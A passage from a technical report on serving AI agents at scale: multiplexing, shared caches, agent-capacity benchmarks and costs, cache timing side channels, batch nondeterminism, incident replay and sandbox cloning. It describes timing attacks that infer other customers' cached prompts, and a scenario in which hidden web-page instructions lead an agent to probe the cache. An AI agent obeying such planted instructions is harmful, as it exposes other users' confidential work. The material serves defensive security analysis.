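Batching still does separate arithmetic for every request. To avoid this, *DataMUX* (Murahari, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) adds a first layer that applies a different fixed transformation to each input and merges the results into a representation the size of a single input. The network processes the merged representation once, and a final layer separates the output into one answer per input.

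On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, mixing 20 inputs raised throughput 11-fold and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Mixing 40 raised throughput 18-fold but lowered accuracy by up to 4 points. The network has to learn to process mixtures, and training time grew almost in proportion to the number of inputs. The tests involved only classification, such as labeling a sentence. An agent writes thousands of tokens that each depend on the earlier ones, so small errors could build up.

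Later work has tried to make the idea more practical. In *MUX-PLMs*, Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues acknowledged that such methods were "not currently performant" and developed new versions for language models. *RevMUX* (2024) keeps the original model fixed to avoid retraining all of it. *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) applies the idea to small image classifiers, where accuracy fell from 97.01% with two tasks at once to 93.09% with eight. DataMUX does not seem to have reached production use for language models, and none of these results shows that it would work for agents.

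### Workers that read each other's cache

Agents on a team normally exchange finished messages, which each recipient must process as new input. *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) instead runs several workers on the same weights and lets them read each other's keys and values while the text is still being written. It arranges the cache like a group chat, with one common block for the task and all finished paragraphs, and a separate block for each worker's current paragraph. Each worker sees the common block, then the others' unfinished paragraphs, then its own. When a worker finishes a paragraph, the program moves that paragraph's cached entries to the end of the common block.

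The same paragraph therefore appears at a different position for each worker. Recomputing it for everyone would be slow, since the work per step would grow with the cube of the number of workers. The program instead uses a property of the rotations that mark a token's position. If R(q, i) is a query rotated for position i, and R(k, j) is a key rotated for position j, then

R(q, i) · R(k, j) = R(q, i − j) · k

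The program can leave thousands of stored keys unchanged and rotate only each worker's current query, so all the workers share a single copy of each block.

Rodionov and colleagues tested two to four workers on mathematics problems with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that they didn't retrain. The workers could divide up a problem, change a plan that had failed and point out each other's mistakes. They sometimes overlooked that another worker had already solved their part, so the program regularly inserted a question about whether a worker's current work was redundant. The workers often noticed the duplication when prompted this way. The method probably suits small teams best, because everything one worker writes lengthens the context of all the others.

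*Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving* (2026) cites Hogwild! Inference, so research on parallel generation has continued, but Hogwild! doesn't seem to be in production use either. Its workers write text that a person can read, unlike agents that communicate only through caches. But a transcript of finished paragraphs would not show how much of an unfinished paragraph another worker had seen when choosing its next word.

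## How many agents the hardware can run, and at what price

Batching, shared context and smaller caches let a chip run more agents. The number also depends on how fast each agent has to work, so a count of agents per chip means little without their speed. Since June 2026, several benchmarks have measured both together, and researchers have used such results to estimate how many agents the world's chips could run.

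### Counting agents at a fixed speed

AA-AgentPerf, a hardware benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, simulates a group of coding agents that each work through one recorded session after another. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* explains that the firm made the recordings by having three open models fix issues in public code repositories. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with an average of 27,000. The benchmark replaces each tool call with a pause as long as a real call might take, with a median of about one second, so it doesn't measure the cost of sandboxes.

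For the launch, Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) set three levels of service for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on the speeds that commercial providers offered:

| Tier | Speed that three quarters of requests must reach | Time in which 95% of requests must get their first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 tokens per second | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 60 tokens per second | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 180 tokens per second | 3 seconds |

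To find a system's capacity at one tier, the program doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range until it finds the highest number that passes. For example, if the system passes with 8 agents and fails with 16, the program tries 12 next.

NVIDIA published these results for its GB300 chip, tested in a rack of 72, and its older H200:

| | GB300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
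| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Agents per megawatt of chip power | 61,400 | 2,600 |
| Who tuned the configuration | NVIDIA | Artificial Analysis |

Both columns are for the slowest tier. NVIDIA's technical post gives that tier's speed as 30 tokens a second, but Artificial Analysis and another NVIDIA post on the same results give 20. The GB300 ran 41 times as many agents per chip and about 24 times as many per megawatt, slightly more than the "up to 20x" NVIDIA advertises.

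Some of this gap may come from tuning. NVIDIA's engineers configured the GB300 themselves, and Artificial Analysis warned that the H200 and AMD's MI355X might have more room for improvement because no vendor had tuned them. But the simple cost model also predicts a large gap. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of HBM, and the weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up at least 0.8 terabytes of that. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20 terabytes, so the same weights take up about 4% of it. At 1.4 agents per chip, the eight H200s run 11 agents, which is too few for them to often share a reading of the same expert's weights. At 57.5 agents per chip, a full GB300 rack would run about 4,100.

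The power figures cover only the processors and their HBM. Dividing agents per chip by agents per megawatt gives about 940 watts for each GB300. A data centre also has to power ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, so it would run fewer agents per megawatt than the table shows.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the benchmark. It now runs fixed numbers of agents and plots total throughput against the speed of each request, instead of searching for the highest number of agents that meets a target. The June counts are also old for serving software, since Artificial Analysis saw configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily at the time.

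### What an hour of one session costs

vLLM's developers published results in September 2026 that allow a calculation of cost per agent. For three open models, they chose the configuration with the highest throughput at which 90% of users still got more than 50 tokens a second. They ran these on AgentX and gave the hourly cost of owning and operating the chips. Dividing that cost by the number of sessions gives the price of a session-hour:

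| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.6 trillion | 428 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Chips | 12 GB300s | 2 B300s | 16 GB300s |
| Sessions at once | 256 | 24 | 48 |
| Sessions per chip | 21.3 | 12 | 3 |
| Hardware cost per hour | $27.72 | $4.52 | $36.96 |
| Hardware cost per session-hour | $0.11 | $0.19 | $0.77 |
| Same tokens at Opus 5 prices, per session-hour | $11.43 | $16.00 | $11.21 |

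MiniMax M3 is the smallest of the three models, but a session on it costs more than one on DeepSeek V4 Pro, mostly because its sessions ran faster. Each processed about 21 million tokens an hour, nearly all of them from the cache, compared with 14 million for DeepSeek. The two models cost almost the same per million tokens, at 0.9 cents for MiniMax and 0.8 cents for DeepSeek. Kimi K3's sessions processed about as many tokens as DeepSeek's but cost more because each token cost about seven times as much. Kimi K3 has less than twice as many weights as DeepSeek, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

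### Why the counts and prices disagree

AgentPerf and vLLM both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s, but AgentPerf ran 57.5 agents per chip and vLLM ran 21.3. The results differ partly because vLLM required more than 50 tokens a second for 90% of users, while AgentPerf's lowest tier requires 20 or 30 for three quarters of requests. vLLM's AgentX sessions are also much longer, with a median input of 142,000 tokens, compared with an average of 27,000 in AgentPerf. Although vLLM ran fewer agents per chip, each chip held more context, roughly 3.0 million tokens compared with AgentPerf's 1.6 million.

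Other differences have the opposite effect. AgentX has longer pauses between turns, which leave more time for other sessions, and vLLM set no limit on the wait for a first token. An AgentX session can also include several subagents, so 256 sessions may at times include more than 256 agents.

Running agents faster makes each token much more expensive. SemiAnalysis lists the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro on racks of GB200 chips at 0.8 cents per million tokens when each user gets 100 tokens a second, and at 17 cents when each gets 200. Doubling the speed makes a token about 21 times as expensive because each chip's throughput falls from about 65,000 tokens a second to about 3,000.

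The difference between hardware cost and API price is even larger. vLLM's developers calculate that the tokens from the DeepSeek test would cost 106 times as much at Opus 5's list prices as the hardware did. But Opus 5 is a different model, and Anthropic doesn't publish its size or what it costs to serve. An API price also has to cover research, training, staff, profit and chips that sit idle when demand is low.

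The hardware figure is a minimum for other reasons too. It assumes that 256 sessions keep the chips busy around the clock. If the machines were full a third of the time and empty otherwise, a DeepSeek session-hour would cost 32 cents. It also uses the owner's cost, about $2.31 an hour for each GB300, whereas Patil paid $6.98 an hour to rent an older H100. And because AgentX replays recorded sessions, the figure leaves out the cost of sandboxes, which for some coding agents could be more than the 11 cents for the model.

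### From memory shipments to millions of agents

In October 2026 Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarised an attempt by Epoch AI to estimate how many agents the world's new AI chips could run. An agent here is one continuously running session. The estimate has four steps:

1. Project how much HBM manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. The supply of this memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make.
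2. Convert the memory into a number of GB300-equivalent chips.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that one such chip can run at the same time.
4. Convert agents into full-time workers. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 forty-hour weeks.

The hardware could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, an overview of the group's research. They would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time employees. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the lowest range, 30 to 60 million agents, for Claude Fable 5.

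AgentPerf and vLLM's results allow a rough check. At AgentPerf's 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million GB300s, and the chips alone would draw about 31 gigawatts. At vLLM's 21.3 agents per chip, they would need 89 million. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025 and put them at about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the world total was equivalent to roughly 8.5 million such chips. Thirty-three million would be about four times that total, which seems possible by the end of 2027, and 89 million would be about ten times.

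If there are 33 million chips, the frontier range is one to five agents per chip. Kimi K3, with three sessions per chip in vLLM's test, is in the middle. So the range is plausible for a very large model, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish how many sessions fit on each chip. Epoch AI's estimate also uses the cost of an hour of agent work. If that cost comes from API prices, the result depends on how much of each price is profit.

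### Testing the assumptions

The estimate describes how many agents the chips could run if they did nothing else. Companies also use them for training, research, video, advertising and other services. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. For their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that a fifth of the compute serves paying customers. If only that fifth ran agents, there would be 7 to 34 million agents on frontier models.

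Some capacity may also be lost between making memory and running finished chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components* compares the supply of parts with the needs of four large chip designers and finds a memory surplus of as much as 38% of supply in the last quarter of 2024. Some of this surplus may go to smaller designers or into stockpiles, and some may be estimation error. Li and Bye add that slow data centre construction could delay the use of finished chips.

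Memory is an especially poor measure of how many agents older hardware can run. An H200 has about half as much HBM as a GB300, so converting by memory alone would count two H200s as one GB300. In AgentPerf, two H200s ran 2.8 agents and one GB300 ran 57.5. Every H200 in the total therefore inflates the estimate, at least for very large models.

Newer chips may make this estimate too low. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports NVIDIA's own measurements of its Vera Rubin racks, which processed up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 racks on recorded coding sessions. Such ratios vary a lot with the required speed, so the gain can be smaller. But if chips sold in 2027 achieve even a third of it, counting them as GB300s misses most of their capacity.

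Demand is harder to estimate than supply. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the compute would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current API prices. AI developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Unless the companies find far more customers, they will have more agents than work for them. Prices are also likely to change. Stewart cites an Epoch AI study that found the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, however, Epoch AI warned of a compute shortage, particularly for work with long contexts, and expected it to raise the price of the best models. A glut could follow a shortage, because data centres take a long time to build.

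### Agent capacity grows faster than raw computing power

The step-time formula shows why chips' arithmetic speed, which people often use to estimate how many agents can run, can mislead: agents with long histories depend more on memory. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposes an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li then combined the index with chip sales data and reports, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

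Each unit of arithmetic capacity could support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before, so a government that tracked only arithmetic would have underestimated the growth in potential agents by that factor. The index compares hardware, so improvements in serving software, such as vLLM's cap on long prefills, should add to this growth.

### Earlier estimates

Before anyone had measured agents per chip, estimates started from the computing power that a human-level AI might need. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), the writer Holden Karnofsky argued that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. *Counting AGIs* (2024) estimated how many AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do most things a person can) could run by dividing the compute likely to be available by the compute each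 would need. It estimated that adding a hundred million AGIs that each did as much work as an ordinary US employee would be roughly like doubling the US workforce.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025), part of a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of its AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI already had enough compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

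| Estimate | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The compute that trained the first human-level AI | Several hundred million copies for a year |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's compute in late 2027 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's compute for running models in 2025 | Tens of millions, on narrow tasks |
| Li and Bye | All AI memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 | 33 to 171 million frontier agents, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro |

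The assumptions behind these estimates differ more than the estimates themselves. *AI 2027* counts a million copies, each producing 500 words (about 670 tokens) a second. At the speed of vLLM's DeepSeek sessions, the same output would take about 11 million agents. *AI 2027* gets that output from 6% of one company's chips, whereas Epoch AI's estimate of 33 to 171 million agents uses all the world's new chips. *AI 2027* gets so much output from so small a share because it assumes specialised chips and much more efficient algorithms.

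Estimates of how many agents could run depend most on how much hardware each copy needs. In Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, changing the model while keeping the same chips moves the number of agents from 33 million to 1.9 billion, a factor of 58. Using all of a company's compute instead of 6% changes the number by a factor of 17. An estimate should therefore state which model the agents would run on and how fast.

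### Open sessions and finished work

A session-hour measures how long an agent runs, not how much it gets done. Dividing the tokens that vLLM's DeepSeek sessions processed by AgentX's median input and output per call gives about 100 model calls and 44,000 output tokens per session-hour. That averages 12 tokens a second, so an agent that writes at 58 tokens a second spends about a fifth of its time writing. The medians may not be typical of the whole test, and a few very long replies would raise the total. Still, agents seem to spend most of a session-hour waiting for tools or for a reply to begin.

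The quality of the result also varies by model. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a test in which models produced spreadsheets, presentations and similar documents from thousands of input files. Kimi K3 averaged nearly an hour per task and met 51% of the grading criteria, second to Claude Fable 5's 56%. A session-hour of Kimi K3 used 77 cents of hardware in vLLM's test, but the model cost more to run on Artificial Analysis' tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Buyers who compare only the price per session-hour would miss how many hours each model needs and how much of its work someone has to redo.

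A large number of agents may also achieve less than their combined hours suggest. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Trammell argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may depend on how well people or AIs can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Two hundred agents can search two hundred files at once, but they can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week. Li and Bye compare agents with full-time workers only by hours, and they note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality of the agents' work varies.

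### Where the savings stop

vLLM's twelve-chip system for DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how the cost changes as the number of sessions grows. Suppose an operator can only add whole systems of this size and wants to keep the same speed:

| Sessions | Chips | Total cost per hour | Cost per session-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $27.72 | $27.72 |
| 64 | 12 | $27.72 | $0.43 |
| 256 | 12 | $27.72 | $0.11 |
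| 257 | 24 | $55.44 | $0.22 |
| 512 | 24 | $55.44 | $0.11 |
| 2,560 | 120 | $277.20 | $0.11 |

The total cost stays the same up to 256 sessions. Beyond that, doubling the sessions roughly doubles both the chips needed and the cost. A million sessions would need about 47,000 GB300 chips and cost about $108,000 an hour on DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 333,000 chips and $770,000 an hour on Kimi K3.

The number of agents grows only roughly in proportion to the hardware. Artificial Analysis found that full racks ran more agents per megawatt than single servers, so an operator can gain by moving from a small system to a rack. Operators of large fleets can also balance load better and keep fewer spare machines relative to the fleet's size.

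Better chips, models and software lower the cost of every agent, but at any given time the next million agents cost about as much as the previous million. A small group can afford to run agents at the scale where each added one costs little. Twelve chips can hold 256 sessions of an open-weights model, which matters for oversight because developers don't control those copies.

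## Leaks and interference between agents that share a server

Sessions are cheap only when many of them share a server, and these often belong to different customers or handle different confidential data. Response times can reveal what other agents have sent, batch size can change what an agent writes, and a software fault can send one agent's text to another. Operators can prevent most of these problems, but each protection makes sessions somewhat more expensive.

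### Response times reveal what is in the cache

A server replies faster to text it has cached, so someone who sends a guessed text and times the reply can infer whether another customer recently sent the same text. The guess has to match from the first token, so this works better for confirming a suspicion than for reading unknown text. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) points out that even a match on public text reveals something. If the text is the published instructions of a coding tool, for example, the match shows that somebody is using the tool and roughly when.

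Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could have sent. One account sent a prompt, then a second account sent another with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed the first token of the second reply. For comparison, they timed replies to completely new prompts. They collected 250 times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

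D = max over t of [H(t) − M(t)]

H(t) is the share of replies to the repeated prompts that had begun by time t, and M(t) is the same share for the new prompts. Gu and colleagues counted a gap D between the two shares as a result only if chance alone would produce one that large in fewer than one in a hundred million tests. With 250 response times for each kind of prompt, D has to be at least about 0.27.

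Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into numbers for search. Its chat model shared caches only within an organisation, as its documentation said. The researchers told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

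The researchers couldn't reconstruct unknown prompts. To do so, they would have had to detect when a guess matched a cached prompt by one more token, and each attempt added their guess to the cache, which spoiled later measurements. They mention a laboratory attack that recovered prompts, but it ran without network delays and needed over 200 measurements per token.

### Separate caches and what they cost

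According to Sun and Xiao, providers now limit cache sharing to a single account. Serving software can do this with a salt, a secret value that differs between customers. Many servers look up cached blocks by a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the block's tokens and the fingerprint of the block before it. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, describes a system that mixes the customer's salt into the first fingerprint:

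h₁ = H(salt, block 1), h₂ = H(h₁, block 2), and so on

The salt also changes every later fingerprint, so two customers who send the same text don't reuse each other's cached blocks. Their caches can still share one pool of memory, so the operator doesn't have to divide it in advance.

Separating customers' caches adds more computation when the customers have more text in common. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that ending sharing between users removes most of the benefit of caching. That may be true of short chats that all begin with the same long instructions, but coding agents mostly reuse their own history. Quilici and colleagues found that 96% of the input in AgentX was reusable, and even a separate cache for every session would preserve that reuse. A session with AgentX's median values has about 6.1 million input tokens, of which 4%, or 244,000, are new. If 32,000 of those are standard instructions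 and tool definitions, as in the system NVIDIA describes, sharing them between sessions would save about 13% of the prefill.

Separate caches for each customer give up less than that, because one customer's sessions can still share the instructions. Sun and Xiao measured a 5.5% loss of throughput on fully loaded prefill machines. Addagada suggests adding the salt only where prompts begin to differ, and estimates from a simulation that this keeps 93% of the benefit of caching. Addagada argues that the part before the salt doesn't identify anyone, but by Sun and Xiao's reasoning, a match on that part would show that somebody is using the tool.

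An account is also a weak boundary between agents, because a company may run hundreds of them under one account, some with confidential data and others reading untrusted web pages. Sun and Xiao warn that hidden instructions in such a page could make an agent probe the cache for what the others are working on. Resellers create the same problem by putting many customers behind a single account. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) lists rate limits as a further defence, but agents legitimately send many requests in quick succession, so a strict limit would slow them down.

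vLLM, SGLang and the provider Fireworks let a client restrict sharing further, down to a single request. For agents, complete isolation of each request would be very wasteful. Every turn is a new request, so the server would have to process about 25 times as many input tokens. It makes more sense to isolate sessions and let all the turns of one session share a cache.

Isonomy, Sun and Xiao's system, keeps one cache for everyone but hides the difference in speed. If a request matches text from outside its own group, the server uses the cached blocks but delays the reply until it would have been ready without them. The chip uses the saved time for other requests, so throughput reaches up to 98.4% of the unprotected level. In tests with eight copies of the model, an observer could tell matches from other requests at most 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing and up to 99% without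 protection. The provider also has to bill a hidden match as new input, because a discount would reveal the match.

This protection works only if agents can't detect each other's load in other ways. Sun and Xiao tested this on the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found no sign that a long prompt changed the response time of an unrelated request. A private server with a few dozen agents may be more exposed, since one long prefill can delay all of them.

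### The same request can get a different answer

Agents in a batch can also affect each other without any information passing between them. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

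The order in which an AI chip adds numbers often depends on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chip that has to add four numbers, a to d, for each request. With one request, one part of the chip computes a + b while another computes c + d, and the chip then adds the two results. With four requests, each part handles whole requests and adds a, b, c and d in turn. The rounding can differ slightly between the two orders. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything after that token may change too.

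Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which the company asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The company set the temperature to zero, so the model always picked the most likely token, but it still got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

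The content of the other requests in a batch doesn't seem to affect a given request's results. In experiments reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), changing the number of requests in the batch often altered a given request's results, but changing the words in the others never did.

Some of the changes affect answers as well as wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially severe in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Agents are probably even more sensitive, because a different command changes what they read next.

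Batch-invariant kernels were slow at first. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presented a faster version within weeks, but recommended it mainly for debugging. The best current methods cost much less:

| Published | Method | Time relative to ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration | 1.6 times |
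| September 2025 | SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.3 times on average |
| November 2026 | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times |
| November 2026 | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

The 2025 tests measured the total time for a set of requests to a small model on one chip, while Xin and colleagues measured the time per output token on models spread over four chips. The table therefore doesn't show that the built-in modes have become slower.

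Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results vary because the software switches between kernels, or changes their settings, as the batch grows. Detent fixes only the few settings that depend on the batch and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. CoRun instead runs each prefill alone and pads every decode batch to the same size, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek's batch-invariant kernels add a negligible delay to decoding.

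With older methods, one customer's request for reproducible output could slow down everyone else's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed reproducible output, but the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

### Replaying an incident

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database. The log records what the agent did, but an investigator may want to restart the agent from just before the decision to see whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the deletion. If the server's load differs from the first run, the investigator can't tell whether the new instruction or a difference in rounding changed the outcome. Rare behaviour is especially hard to reproduce. If it occurs 8 times in 1,000, like the less common birthplace in the Feynman test, an investigator needs about 370 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at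 least once.

Batch-invariant kernels help, but they don't guarantee an exact replay. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations of vLLM's deterministic mode and two of SGLang's, varying the batch, the size of the prefill pieces and the state of the cache. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave identical results in every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some tests of every kind. An agent's next step can therefore depend on whether the server kept its cache during a tool call or had to recompute it.

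An operator can record the causes of the variation instead of preventing it. Cankaya found that unmodified serving software reproduces its numbers exactly if the type of chip, the software, the model's set-up and the batch size are the same. The exceptions were certain kernels for compressed models, which add numbers in an unpredictable order. Of these four conditions, only the batch size changes constantly, so the server has to log just one extra number for each pass through the model. Judging by Qin and colleagues' results, a log for agents should also include the size of each prefill piece and how much of the prompt came from the cache.

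Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mainly interested in checking compliance with international AI agreements. An inspector could recompute a sample of a data centre's outputs and compare the rounding. An operator who secretly ran extra agents in the same batch would risk a mismatch, although some batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave the same result. Batch-invariant kernels would remove this evidence, because the output would no longer depend on how many agents shared the batch.

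### When text ends up in the wrong place

A fault in the cache can corrupt an agent's context without slowing the server, as in the SGLang test where a model retrieved only 2 of 128 planted facts. SemiAnalysis traces that fault to combining prefix caching with separate machines for prefill and decode. The prefill machine sent only the part of the cache after the shared prefix, but the decode machine required a complete cache in a different layout. SGLang's developers also fixed a fault on AMD chips that could overwrite memory while a request still needed the old contents. An operator can look for such faults by planting facts in long test prompts and regularly checking whether the model can retrieve them.

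In theory, a server could also give an agent a block from someone else's text if that block had the same fingerprint as the agent's own. Vosti, the server built by Qin and colleagues, rules this out by comparing the tokens themselves before it reuses a block.

In the confirmed cases of customers receiving other people's content, however, the fault was in ordinary software around the model. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) disclosed that its Vertex AI service had sent some replies from third-party models to the wrong recipients. GitHub told affected Copilot users that this had happened to about 9.2 in every million replies it got through Google from two Claude models between 10 August and 23 September 2025. GitHub stopped using the service within two hours of learning of the problem. It couldn't identify the recipients because it doesn't log replies. Tenable's *CVE-2025-11915* (2025),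 a security database entry for the flaw, attributes it to connections getting out of sync between the model and a proxy, a program that passes requests on.

OpenAI had a similar fault in March 2023. A bug in a caching library showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats and may have exposed billing details of about 1.2% of Plus subscribers, according to the security company cside. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026) that several developers said they had received other users' output during a Claude outage in June 2026. The article treats these reports as unconfirmed.

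A reply sent to the wrong agent could reveal private text. It could also contain a request to run a command, which the receiving agent's harness might then run in the wrong sandbox. Neither separate caches nor batch-invariant kernels would prevent that.

### How much isolation to buy

The strictest protection is a separate server for each customer, who then pays the whole fixed cost. On vLLM's twelve-chip system for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a customer with 64 sessions would pay 43 cents per session-hour, compared with 11 cents on a full system. Separate caches for each account and Detent's fixed settings are cheap by comparison. A private server doesn't by itself isolate the customer's own agents from each other, so a company with hundreds of agents would still need separate caches for those with access to confidential data.

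Separate caches would increase memory use the most for subagents forked from one history. The hundred subagents in the earlier example would need 399 gigabytes instead of 23. But because they all start with the same text, isolating that part of their caches would protect very little. An operator can let them share that part and use separate caches for agents that have different data.

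## Copying the computers that agents work in, and keeping agents inside them

Forked agents can share a KV cache, but a coding agent also needs a sandbox to work in. The sandbox holds files, such as a code repository and its libraries, and runs processes, such as a compiler or a test database. Most coding agents also need some network access, at least to download packages, and many need credentials, such as passwords or tokens, to publish code or read a company's data. Files and processes account for most of a sandbox's hardware cost, but the damage an agent can do outside the sandbox depends mostly on its network access and credentials.

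### Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

A container is a group of ordinary processes on the host, the physical server. Linux gives these processes their own view of the files and the network and limits how much memory and processor time they use. But all the containers on a host share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code in one container take over the whole host.

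A user-space kernel such as Google's gVisor intercepts the sandbox's system calls (requests to the kernel), handles most of them itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. Each call takes longer, which slows down programs that open thousands of small files, as many compilers do.

A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation hardware separates it from the host, and a small program called the virtual machine monitor handles the microVM's disk and network. Amazon wrote one such monitor, Firecracker, for its cloud services. Amazon's specification for a small machine allows at most 125 milliseconds from the start command to the machine's first program, and about 5 megabytes of memory for the monitor.

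| | Container | User-space kernel | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that the agent's code calls | The host's | A substitute that runs as an ordinary program | Its own |
| Start time, without preparation | Usually under a second | Usually under a second | At most 125 ms in Firecracker's specification |
| Extra memory | Very little | The substitute kernel | About 5 MB for the monitor, plus a kernel |
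| Isolation from the host | Weakest | Stronger | Usually strongest |

The start times leave out preparation, which can take much longer. An operator who switches from containers to microVMs still has to fetch the software, install libraries and start the agent's tools. Copying a machine that is already running avoids most of this work.

### Freezing a machine and copying it

With microVMs, the procedure has four steps:

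1. The operator starts one machine, installs the software, downloads the repository and launches the programs that the agents will need.
2. The monitor pauses the machine and saves its memory, its disk and the state of its processor. This is the snapshot.
3. For each clone, the host starts a new monitor and maps the saved memory into it without copying anything. All the clones use the same physical pages, which are usually 4 kilobytes each, and the host marks these pages as read-only.
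4. When a clone tries to write to a page, the processor interrupts it. The host copies that one page, gives the copy to the clone and lets the write go ahead. The other clones keep using the original.

vLLM handles shared KV blocks by the same copy-on-write method, but memory pages are easier to share. Changing one token invalidates the cache for all the text after it, whereas changing one page has no effect on the others. Clones can therefore diverge anywhere and still share the rest. If a harness also forks the agent's KV cache, the new agent starts with both the history and the files it refers to.

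Suppose the frozen machine has M gigabytes of memory and each of N clones changes a fraction f of its pages. Together they need

M + NfM

gigabytes. For 1,000 clones of a 2-gigabyte machine that each change 5% of their pages, that is 2 + 1,000 × 0.05 × 2 = 102 gigabytes, compared with 2,000 for separate machines. The saving shrinks as the clones do more work:

| Pages that each clone changes | Memory for 1,000 clones | Average per clone |
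|---|---|---|
| 5% | 102 GB | 0.1 GB |
| 20% | 402 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 50% | 1,002 GB | 1 GB |

Even reading a file from disk can use up memory, because the clone's kernel normally keeps a copy there, which counts as a write. If 1,000 clones each read the same 100-megabyte file after the snapshot, the host stores it 1,000 times, and those copies take as much space as all the changes in the 5% example. If the operator reads the file once before taking the snapshot, the clones can share that copy.

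The host can also merge identical memory pages. But writing to a merged page takes slightly longer, so an attacker can find out what another sandbox has in memory, much as response times reveal the contents of a shared prefix cache. Firecracker's documentation advises operators who serve several customers to turn merging off.

### What each copy needs of its own

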